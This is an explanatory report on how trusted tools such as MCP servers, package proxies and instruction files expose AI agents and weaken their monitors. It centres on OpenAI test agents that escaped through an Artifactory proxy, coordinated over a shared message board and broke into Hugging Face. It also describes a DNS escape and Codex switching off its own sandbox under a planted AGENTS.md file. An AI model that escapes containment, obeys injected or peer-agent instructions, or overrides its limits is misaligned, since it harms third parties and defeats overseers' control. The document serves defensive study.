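# Trusted tools as a route to compromising AI agents and their monitors

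## What it means for an agent's tool to be trusted

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as reading files, running programs, searching the web and sending messages. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the agent scaffold, gives the model its tools, runs the actions the model requests and returns the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used scaffolds, both built mainly for writing and repairing software.

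Most of the tools are ordinary programs: package installers (which download software components), editor and browser extensions, email connectors, security scanners, and the shell commands developers type to operate a computer. Someone approves such a tool once, by installing it or clicking a button, and the agent can then use it any number of times without a new check. This permission is called standing trust. In 2025 and 2026, attackers hijacked or tampered with several tools that had standing trust, and other tools caused harm with no attacker involved.

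### One request, step by step

When a developer types "fix this bug and email the client", much of what the agent does next depends on choices the developer made weeks earlier. They installed the scaffold and some editor extensions, logged in to a code repository and a mail account, and connected the mail account to the agent through an MCP server. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, and an MCP server is a program that uses it to offer tools to an agent. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes three parts of MCP. The host is the application the user sees, which runs the model and enforces permissions. A client inside the host exchanges messages with the server, and the server does the work on the outside system, in this case the mail account.

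The agent works in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's scaffold. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its own instructions, a list of available tools with a description of each, and the developer's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The first prompt already depends on the developer's earlier decision to trust the MCP server, because the server supplies the descriptions of the mail tools. Bolin notes that a server can change its list of tools while running, so the developer who approved the server may never have seen the current list.

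The model now calls a tool to open the bug report and the relevant source files. This usually doesn't require the developer's approval. Claude Code, for example, runs a built-in set of read-only commands without a permission prompt. A stranger may have written the bug report, and its text is now in the same prompt as the developer's request.

Next the model edits the code and asks to run the project's tests. The scaffold checks the request against an allowlist, a list of commands, programs, websites or services that the agent may use without asking. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes deny, ask and allow rules, which the scaffold tries in that order, applying the first that matches. The scaffold enforces these rules itself, so text in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the scaffold permits. If the developer once chose "don't ask again" for the test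 command, the scaffold saved a rule that covers later sessions anywhere in the same repository. That rule matches only the wording of the command, so it applies regardless of what the program behind the name does today or what the tests contain after the agent's edits.

The repair may also need a new component. The installer fetches it from a package registry, a public store such as npm or PyPI. If the machine has no internet access, the installer gets the component through an internal server called a package proxy, like the one in OpenAI's test environment. The developer is then also trusting whoever published the component and the publishers of any further components it needs.

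The last step is sending the email. The mail tool runs with the developer's credentials, so the mail provider accepts the login and sends the message. In Claude Code, a single rule can allow every tool that an MCP server offers, in which case the developer may not be asked to approve the email. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach, may not help either. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. After the email is sent, the server returns a line of text reporting success, the scaffold adds it to the prompt, and the model tells the developer that the job is done. The server would return the same text if it had also sent a copy of the email somewhere else.

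### Why people grant it

The alternative to standing trust is to ask the user every time, and users tire of that quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, and 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for such commands or used a mode that skips the prompts. Most of the approved commands were probably harmless, as Anthropic says, but the figures suggest that standing trust is close to the norm for coding agents.

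Computer scientists objected to remembered permissions long before AI agents existed. One of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, is "complete mediation", which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism towards any proposal to gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, and wanted remembered results updated whenever someone's authority changed.

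An allowlist satisfies part of this principle, because the scaffold consults its rules at each call. But the judgement behind a rule goes stale when the program, the server or the surrounding data changes, while the rule keeps the developer's authority. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the same problem in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance it wrote with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. If a system evaluates permissions only once, at start-up, an attacker can exploit what the agencies call a stale "allow" decision.

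### Four ways a trusted tool can fail

**Someone replaces or alters the tool.** This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches victims through software or a service they already rely on. Errico and colleagues describe attackers who publish their own MCP servers and others who alter a server after people have come to trust it. An attacker can also publish a malicious tool under a name similar to that of a legitimate one. A listing in a registry is weak evidence of safety. When Errico and colleagues examined the MCP registry in 2025, it required publishers to prove they owned a code repository or web domain, but it did not require a code review or malware scan.

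**A tool can have a flaw** even when its makers are honest and the copy is genuine. Errico and colleagues cite a bug in the MCP service of Asana, a project-management software company, that exposed data across customers' accounts. They also cite mcp-remote, a connector with more than 437,000 downloads, which could let a malicious server run code on the machine of anyone who connected to that server. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day if someone exploits it before the maker knows about it.

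**The tool works as designed on hostile input.** For example, a mail connector may correctly fetch a malicious email. With agents, this failure usually takes the form of prompt injection, where someone places text in material an agent reads and the agent wrongly follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C and published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may comply. David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes its staff under partial names.

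**The tool can do more than its approver realised.** This can cause harm even without an attacker. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant with access to a gym's booking system. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had asked for a booking but had not approved either step, and the assistant could not undo the removal. The agencies' joint guidance gives another example, a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

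Real incidents often combine these failures, but distinguishing them is useful because their remedies differ and sometimes conflict. Pinning, which fixes a dependency to one reviewed version, protects against a tampered update because later changes do not arrive automatically. However, it also keeps a flawed version in place after the maker has repaired it, and it does nothing about hostile input. The remedy with the widest effect is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Saltzer and Schroeder justified the principle mainly as a way to limit the damage from an accident or error. For example, a mail tool that can write drafts but not send them is less dangerous under any of these failures.

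### Why an agent makes an old problem worse

Programs misused their authority long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers there had given a compiler, a program that translates source code, permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler destroy the records.

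Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. It held authority from both the company and the user, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy also pointed out that the code for debugging output was correct when it was written, but became wrong when someone else later granted the compiler its extra permission. Finding the problem would have meant re-examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

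An agent can be confused far more easily than a compiler, because it acts on the text it reads. A database can keep commands and data apart, but David C argues that current language models cannot, because they predict the next piece of text from all the text so far. Training and filters make injection harder but not impossible. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the text may gain use of the agent's tools. On that view, the damage depends on what the tools can do, and the designer's best protection is a fixed limit on actions that does not rely on the model's judgement. David C expects that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Later models have become much harder to fool, however. In tests that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, three Claude models running with the company's automated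 checks each resisted all 720 injection attempts, made up of ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. These results are encouraging evidence about those scenarios, but they do not prove that the models have a boundary between commands and data.

An agent also takes many steps that nobody watches. Bolin notes that it could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, between the user's message and the reply. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a review of 116 papers, reports as one of its main observations that individually authorised actions can combine to cause harm. For example, a support agent routinely reads customers' messages, looks up accounts and sends emails, and together these actions are enough to leak a customer's account details.

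The agent also inherits its user's access. Errico and colleagues describe a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and the customer support system. Each connection is useful, but once the support system is connected, an instruction planted in a support ticket could lead the agent to fetch records from the warehouse and post them externally. An engineer joining two of these systems in the traditional way would have read their specifications and reviewed the security of the link. With MCP, the product manager can make the connections alone and may not realize that doing so is a security decision.

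### Monitors rely on tools as well

A monitor is a person, program or model that watches an agent's actions and can raise an alarm or stop them. Companies often rely on monitors to catch what permissions miss. But a monitor sees the agent through other tools, chiefly logs, scanners and approval prompts, and people tend to give those tools standing trust too.

Logs record which account acted, and a hijacked agent acts under its own valid account. The joint guidance illustrates this with an invented procurement agent whose owners reviewed its permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. The agencies add that tools may operate in parts of the system that the monitor doesn't cover. In another scenario, an update agent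 deletes the firewall logs because a user included that request with one for a routine patch. The agencies recommend preventing agents from writing to logs at all.

Approval prompts work only if the person is still reading them. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also making the case for its automated alternative. These caveats don't explain the decline over a session as easily as they explain the low overall rate.

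That alternative, called auto mode, sends actions to a classifier, a model that blocks those it judges harmful. The classifier caught 89% of the same commands, which suggests it is a better monitor than a tired person. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans since August 2026. Standing trust can still let a command run without the classifier's review, because although Anthropic sets aside allow rules broad enough to permit any code, narrower rules can approve a command before the classifier checks it.

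The public cases from 2025 and 2026 involve very different products, but they can be compared on five points: what people trusted, who granted the trust, what the tool could reach, who noticed the failure, and what changed afterwards. The person who granted the trust is often not the person whose data was at risk. Who noticed the failure is a rough test of the monitors, since discovery by an outside researcher or a customer usually means the operator's own checks missed it. Afterwards, a company can withdraw a bad version of a tool within hours but leave the next version with the same permissions.

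## The package proxy in OpenAI's test environment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on isolated machines reached the public internet through the test network's package proxy. They then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do either. In an August technical report, OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents mounting an unauthorised attack. In a separate joint investigation, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them joined the attack (METR, 2026).

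The proxy was a commercial product that OpenAI had installed on its own network, and no outsider had tampered with it. It had flaws that its maker did not know about, and it also let agents do things that OpenAI had not planned for when connecting the test machines to it.

### Why isolated machines had a package proxy

Before OpenAI releases a model, it tests what the model can do. In each task of one test, ExploitGym, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software to retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI runs ExploitGym without the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work in its products, because they would hide the model's full ability. For security, OpenAI gave each run its own container, an isolated environment for running programs, with tools such as a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. Separate controls governed what the container could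 reach over the network.

OpenAI did not want the containers to contact public registries directly when installing packages, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package manager from the software company JFrog, as a proxy inside the research network. OpenAI expected this to reduce outside access and make installation more reliable. Some runs also had WebCache, a service that let agents read web content under central controls.

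A proxy that fetches packages from the internet needs its own internet connection. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published with the technical report, Artifactory's connection was only for downloading and installing packages. But the software did not reliably enforce this limit. An agent that could make Artifactory send other requests could reach the internet through it, making Artifactory a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story. The isolation of the test machines therefore depended on how well Artifactory, a package manager, resisted misuse.

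Artifactory also connected the test machines to one another. Many runs logged in to it with the same credential, which let agents store files as well as fetch packages, so a file left by one run was visible to others. An agent that only installs packages doesn't need to store files. A separate, read-only login for each run would have followed the principle of least privilege and made the first stage of the incident much harder.

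### From a note to an administrator account

According to OpenAI, agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on April 20. The misuse that led to July's events began in May, during training. On May 8 an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept searching for a way to complete it and tried to reach the files through Artifactory. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later, an agent that was missing a protein database file left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it.

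From May 13, other agents found notes like this one and added their own, and Artifactory gradually became a message board. The shared credential already allowed the agents to write files, so they did not need to break into anything to do this.

Agents did need a flaw to reach the internet. By May 26 they had found and used a server-side request forgery, in which a user makes a server send requests that the user could not send directly. Information on the message board helped them do this. On the same day, agents in an unrelated run misused WebCache. They found Hugging Face login tokens that users had accidentally made public, and used them to create a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face's site. This episode shows that a service meant for reading the web could also be used to write to it, though OpenAI has no evidence that the episode was connected to the July intrusion.

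On June 26, during an ExploitGym run, agents used a flaw in how Artifactory renewed login tokens to turn the ordinary shared credential into administrator rights. They created administrator accounts and installed add-ons that let them run their own commands on the Artifactory server.

On June 27 OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert because something inside the research network was scanning for reachable services. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a stepping stone to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI's report doesn't say why. Staff may have found the alert less alarming because ExploitGym is a test of hacking, so some activity that looks like hacking is expected. The run continued, even though responders had correctly identified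 the problem two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

### A rebuild that held for two days

The first interruption came late on July 4, when the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it crash. On July 5, while restoring the service, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and the add-ons that could run commands. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and opened a security incident.

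A rebuilt copy came online early on July 6. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable token functions and restricted the types of requests agents could make. It also reported the token flaw to JFrog. The cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

These were sensible repairs for an Artifactory break-in, but the proxy still connected the test machines to a service with internet access. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt copy failed. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt copy came online, an agent reached a public bug-tracking site. Later that day, an agent started a new message board by writing messages into folder names. The rebuilt service accepted these folders without a login, as OpenAI acknowledges in its summary, so removing the shared credential had not closed this channel.

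The agents that restarted the message board ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when the first board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that the model had sometimes earned rewards for probing its surroundings, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on. Rebuilding Artifactory had wiped the old messages but could not undo what the model had learned, so a hole in a training environment can have effects that last after someone closes it.

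The clearest example of the proxy undermining the rest of the design came on July 9, when an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then exploited flaws in Artifactory and got out through the exception OpenAI had made for package downloads.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

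The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on them inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. According to OpenAI, most agents already had the correct flag through a shortcut. But some had read the public ExploitGym paper, which explains that the test also checks whether the model used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the intrusion did not improve the agents' scores.

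On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Early on July 11, an agent used that kind of access to upload a specially made dataset. Hugging Face's servers process datasets automatically, and a flaw in that processing caused one server to return its own configuration, including credentials. That afternoon, agents exploited a second flaw to run commands on the servers. Like the mail connector that correctly fetches a malicious email, the dataset service was performing its normal function on hostile input, but unlike the connector, it also had flaws.

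According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of servers in under 13 hours. By July 13 the agents had run code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging, private network and cloud accounts. They also altered a private source repository and opened a draft change to its code, but nobody merged the change into the product.

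The agents also affected customers of other companies. They took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it to reach Hugging Face. The application did not require a login. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not affected. The agents also stored files in a user's account at a company that OpenAI does not name, using a credential that someone had left in public. Because the credential was valid, the company had no obvious way to know that the account's owner was not the one using it.

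Most of the activity came from the unreleased research model. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards for the test.

One agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on. This closely resembles prompt injection, except that the instruction came from another agent rather than a person. Other agents refused to take part. Going by METR's figures, about 500 of the agents on the message board stayed out of the attack, though they may not all have done so on principle. Individual refusals did not protect Hugging Face, because hundreds of other agents had the same access.

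### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool raised the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents, after detecting unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. The agents that triggered it were attacking OpenAI's internal systems, in a run that had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's responders began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents gained control of the machine running Artifactory and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with monitoring.

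On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Its staff had already replaced two of those credentials during their own investigation, and had also seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in their records. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on July 21. During the clean-up it removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. It first blocked the research machines from using Artifactory, then removed the proxy from that environment.

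By July 19, agents had been using Artifactory to reach the internet, on and off, for nearly eight weeks. During that time, OpenAI monitored its research network with a cybersecurity tool, which produced the alerts of June 27 and July 19. The company also used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated systems examine a model's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company concentrated this monitoring on models in use by staff and the main training runs of its most advanced models, which it regarded as the highest risk. The chain-of-thought monitoring did not cover the ExploitGym evaluations.

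This was a serious gap, because the agents' reasoning was often explicit. OpenAI quotes one agent describing its attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". The company had also left out the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions in its coding product. When it later ran that reviewer on a sample of the July runs, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. Because it chose runs it already knew were harmful, they give little indication of how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in everyday testing.

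The shared credential probably also made detection harder. If hundreds of runs log in under one name, the name in a log does not show which run stored a file or sent a request, so investigators must work that out from other evidence. OpenAI had listed poor visibility into a model's network activity among the risks its environment was supposed to reduce.

An internal team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, and the June 27 responders also identified the board. But the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know that the board existed or understand its significance. They treated the incident as a compromised Artifactory server, for which a rebuild was a reasonable response. If they had known that separate test runs were sharing methods for reaching the internet, they might have kept the tests closed for longer. OpenAI accepts that some early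 signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI also writes that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, because agents were back on the internet a little over three days before they obtained secrets from the first Hugging Face server, so there was plenty to detect. However, OpenAI's researchers had used what they learned from the incident to improve the monitors' ability to recognise this type of behaviour, and then tested them on records of the same incident. A monitor will usually do better on such a test than on a new kind of attack. A page also might not have stopped the breach, since an alert reached staff on June 27 and they let the run continue.

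OpenAI's August measures were meant to address that second problem. The company paused one type of training on its newest models for two weeks and required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default was the opposite on June 27, when the run continued because nobody had seen a need to stop it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

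### JFrog's fixes

JFrog published eight flaws in Artifactory on July 27 and announced the same day, in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), that it had released a fix in version 7.161. JFrog's cloud customers already had the fix, but those who run Artifactory on their own machines, as OpenAI did, had to upgrade.

It is still unclear which of the eight flaws the agents used. OpenAI describes several Artifactory weaknesses by their effects, including the forged requests, the token renewal flaw and another flaw that let agents run code on the server on July 13. It gives an official identifier for only one, CVE-2026-66384. That flaw let an agent place its own software image in Artifactory's store under the name of a trusted one. A test machine that requested the trusted image could then have received and run the agent's version. The agent was trying to take over the machine it was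 supposed to attack in its test. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any other run used the false image.

That attempt was a supply-chain attack inside OpenAI's network, and it points to a risk beyond internet access. A package proxy supplies software to every machine that trusts it, so whoever controls the proxy can affect machines that had nothing to do with the original problem. For other organisations that run Artifactory, version 7.161 is the sensible choice whether or not the agents exploited a particular flaw, so the missing identifiers matter less.

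JFrog presents the case as a success for rapid repair. In an update on August 5, it said that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, but did not say which event it meant. If JFrog meant the incident that responders opened on July 5, then agents were on the internet again within about four hours of the end of those two days, through flaws that nobody had yet reported. If it meant the alert of July 19, the claim fits the dates better but leaves out everything that had happened since May. JFrog has a commercial interest in the more flattering account. Its argument for speed is still fair, since a known flaw is dangerous until it is fixed, and on July 19 the agents also exploited a Linux flaw that was already public. But patching cannot protect against a flaw that only the attacker has found, and the agents found several of these within weeks.

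JFrog's update also says that agents had used a leftover file-upload credential as a shared memory. It advises customers to assume that agents will find and use anything within their reach, advice that applies to any proxy.

### The September incident

A real incident tested OpenAI's new monitoring on September 20, while an internal research model was training on a task that involved searching the web. The model was not supposed to have live internet access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had arranged for the agent's internet traffic to go to a stored, offline copy of the web.

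The weak point this time was the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Programs look up names constantly, so even a restricted network often needs some form of DNS. OpenAI filtered these lookups, but the agent found a gap in the filter and used it to reach the public internet, where it accessed a public chatbot service. No package proxy was involved, but the design had a similar weakness, because a routine supporting service gave the agent a way through a boundary that OpenAI believed was closed.

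Detection was far faster than in July. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. An automatic system should then have shut down the training run, but it failed, and the run continued for about two and a half more hours before OpenAI stopped it. If staff classed this as one of the most serious alerts, the August rule called for a pause within half an hour of staff being paged.

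OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In the statement that IANS quotes, the company said its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe) had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. Monitoring did detect the escape, but detection is useful only if someone or something then ends the escape. The safety case therefore also depended on OpenAI being able to stop a run promptly, and the failed shutdown showed that it could not yet do so.

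During the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for future safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run of this type on their most advanced models. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases of the standard required in aviation or nuclear power. Training resumed on October 1 after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

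### The October redesign

On October 23, OpenAI described a new design for its research environment in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The main change is that its most advanced models no longer have live internet access during training. They work in what the company calls an "offline world". According to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, they use a stored version of the web instead.

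This goes further than OpenAI's August plan, which kept high-risk work away from the internet but let some other research fetch live pages, case by case and under the same security controls. Each exception requires a service that can connect to both the internet and the isolated environment, the arrangement that failed in July. Removing live access makes that service unnecessary, but models then cannot practise on current web pages, and someone has to choose and copy in the material they will need. Security then depends on how well that is done, because a malicious package that staff copy into an offline environment is still malicious, although it has much less chance of sending anything out.

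A stored web is not enough by itself, since the September agent was also supposed to be limited to one. OpenAI therefore combines it with several independent layers of isolation, a principle it set out in August. Model-written code runs in a virtual machine that restricts its access to the underlying computer. Separate network controls apply at the sandbox and across the wider cluster of machines, and further controls are meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits. OpenAI also wants to isolate, restrict or replace any supporting service that the models can still reach. In July, a flaw in one such service, Artifactory, was enough to get an agent onto the internet. Under the new design, an agent that takes over a supporting service should still be blocked from the internet by controls that the service does not run.

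Independence is hard to judge from a design document. Two firewalls may depend on the same administrator account or the same mistaken list of permitted addresses. Research environments also change from week to week, and OpenAI notes that several unrelated changes can combine to open an unintended gap. The redesign therefore includes constant testing, in which OpenAI has its strongest models look for ways through the boundary. A model that is good at finding such gaps is also the kind of system the boundary has to hold, so OpenAI has to contain its testers as carefully as the models it is training.

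OpenAI has also worked on the shutdown problem. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, compared with two and a half hours in September. The 35 seconds do not include the time staff spend reading an alert and deciding what to do.

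## Packages that coding agents install on their own

A developer who needs to draw charts or read spreadsheets usually downloads a package that someone else has published on npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). Coding agents do the same, often without asking. OpenAI's agents used a package proxy to get out of their test network, but a package can also do harm directly, because its code runs with the access of whoever installs it.

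### What happens during an installation

To install a package, a coding agent needs its name, which may come from the project's files, a web page, an error message or the model's own memory. The installer looks up the name in a registry and downloads whatever package currently holds it, normally in the newest version unless the project specifies another. It also downloads the package's dependencies, the other packages it needs, which may have dependencies of their own. Some packages run a script during installation, for example to compile a component for the user's type of computer. The script has the user's access, so on a developer's machine it can often read source code and saved credentials and send them elsewhere before anyone has used the package.

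A developer installing a package by hand could first look it up, notice that it was a day old, or wonder why a payroll program needed a colour library. Many developers never did this, so it was a weak defence. With an agent, the check can disappear, because if a saved rule already permits the install command, nobody sees the package's name. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a test by 0DIN, an AI security group, in which Claude Code installed a project's requirements, hit a routine error and ran the suggested fix, which gave the testers remote control of the machine. A developer might have made the same mistake, but would have had to read the error first.

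Agents also install packages often. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports measurements by the security company Bloom Security across dozens of organisations. Bloom found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine. The second figure is hard to reconcile with Bloom's other finding of two or three direct installations a day on developer machines, or 60 to 90 a month. Even the lower rate is more than most people would research one by one, and it excludes dependencies.

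### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, 2026, describes how an agent on a customer's computer tried to install function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, and its product blocked the installation. The agent was working in the Downloads folder and following a file there called AGENTS.md, and nobody knew how the file had got there. Developers put a file with this name in a project folder to give coding agents lasting instructions, such as how to run the tests, and Codex reads it on start-up.

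Forever attributes this to a combination of two harmless features. Agents obey the instruction file in the folder where they work, and a web page can save a file to Downloads without a click, choosing both its name and its contents. Operating systems make users approve a downloaded program before it runs, but a text file needs no approval. Codex only follows instruction files in trusted folders, but Markovic (2026) explains in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that Downloads becomes a trusted folder once the user has worked there. The user trusts the folder based on what it contains at the time, but any website can add files to it later.

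Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, reproduced the attack in an isolated virtual machine, using the file from the customer's computer, which looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. When they opened Codex in the file's folder and gave it any task, it first changed its own settings to add an MCP server chosen by the attacker, and starting that server installed the package. Codex ran the program specified in the file in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. The figure therefore measures how often Codex followed the planted instructions, which is what matters for other attacks of this type.

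The changed settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, would run the attacker's command. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, adds that the Codex sandbox blocked the download at first. Codex then got around the block by starting another process with the sandbox and approval prompts switched off, an option that Forever says the model wrote itself.

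Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote their own instruction file for it, modelled on the attacker's, with a request to send Claude Code's traffic through what looked like a company's internal gateway. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses ones that look wrong, but it made the change in about half of the tests. Each request Claude Code then sent delivered the user's login token to the researchers' server, which let them use the account. According to Cornelißen, they also got code to run within the same session in about a fifth of the tests. The 90% and 50% figures are not directly comparable, because Codex was running a program and Claude Code was changing a setting.

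All these numbers come from Forever, which has a product to sell, and Cornelißen points out that nobody has checked them independently. The same applies to Forever's estimate that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads. Those customers appear to be companies, so a company may be counted even if only one employee does this.

Forever writes that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that neither company had responded publicly by November 2. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) notes that both advise users to start agents in a project's own folder. That is good advice, but the companies could do more than Forever suggests. An agent could refuse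 to treat Downloads as a trusted folder, or ask for new approval before changing any setting that affects the whole computer. Either change would have made this attack much harder, though neither would eliminate prompt injection.

Attackers can plant instructions elsewhere too. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet, another security company, used fake bug reports in tests that ended in June 2026, and that agents at more than 100 companies ran its test code. In Tenet's demonstration, the code came as an npm package. NVIDIA's AI Red Team found the reverse sequence, in which a malicious package writes an AGENTS.md file that Codex then follows. NVIDIA acknowledges that such an attacker can already run code on the machine. The attack adds influence over the agent's later work.

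### Names that nobody owned

Language models sometimes invent plausible package names. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for agents to install the package, without having to plant the name where agents will find it. This practice is called slopsquatting.

The security company Aikido traced one such name, react-codeshift, which combines the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. It first appeared in a set of 47 AI-written skills, which are files that teach a coding agent how to do particular tasks. Apparently nobody had tested them. By the time a researcher found the name and registered it as a precaution, it had spread to 237 code repositories as people copied the files, and someone had translated the instructions into Japanese. The package kept getting a couple of downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to agents following the skills. Google Cloud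 warns about such copying because one bad instruction file can reach many projects.

Checking whether a package name exists helps only until someone registers it. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* found that coding agents with validation steps, including Claude Code and Codex, invent fewer package names but still invent some.

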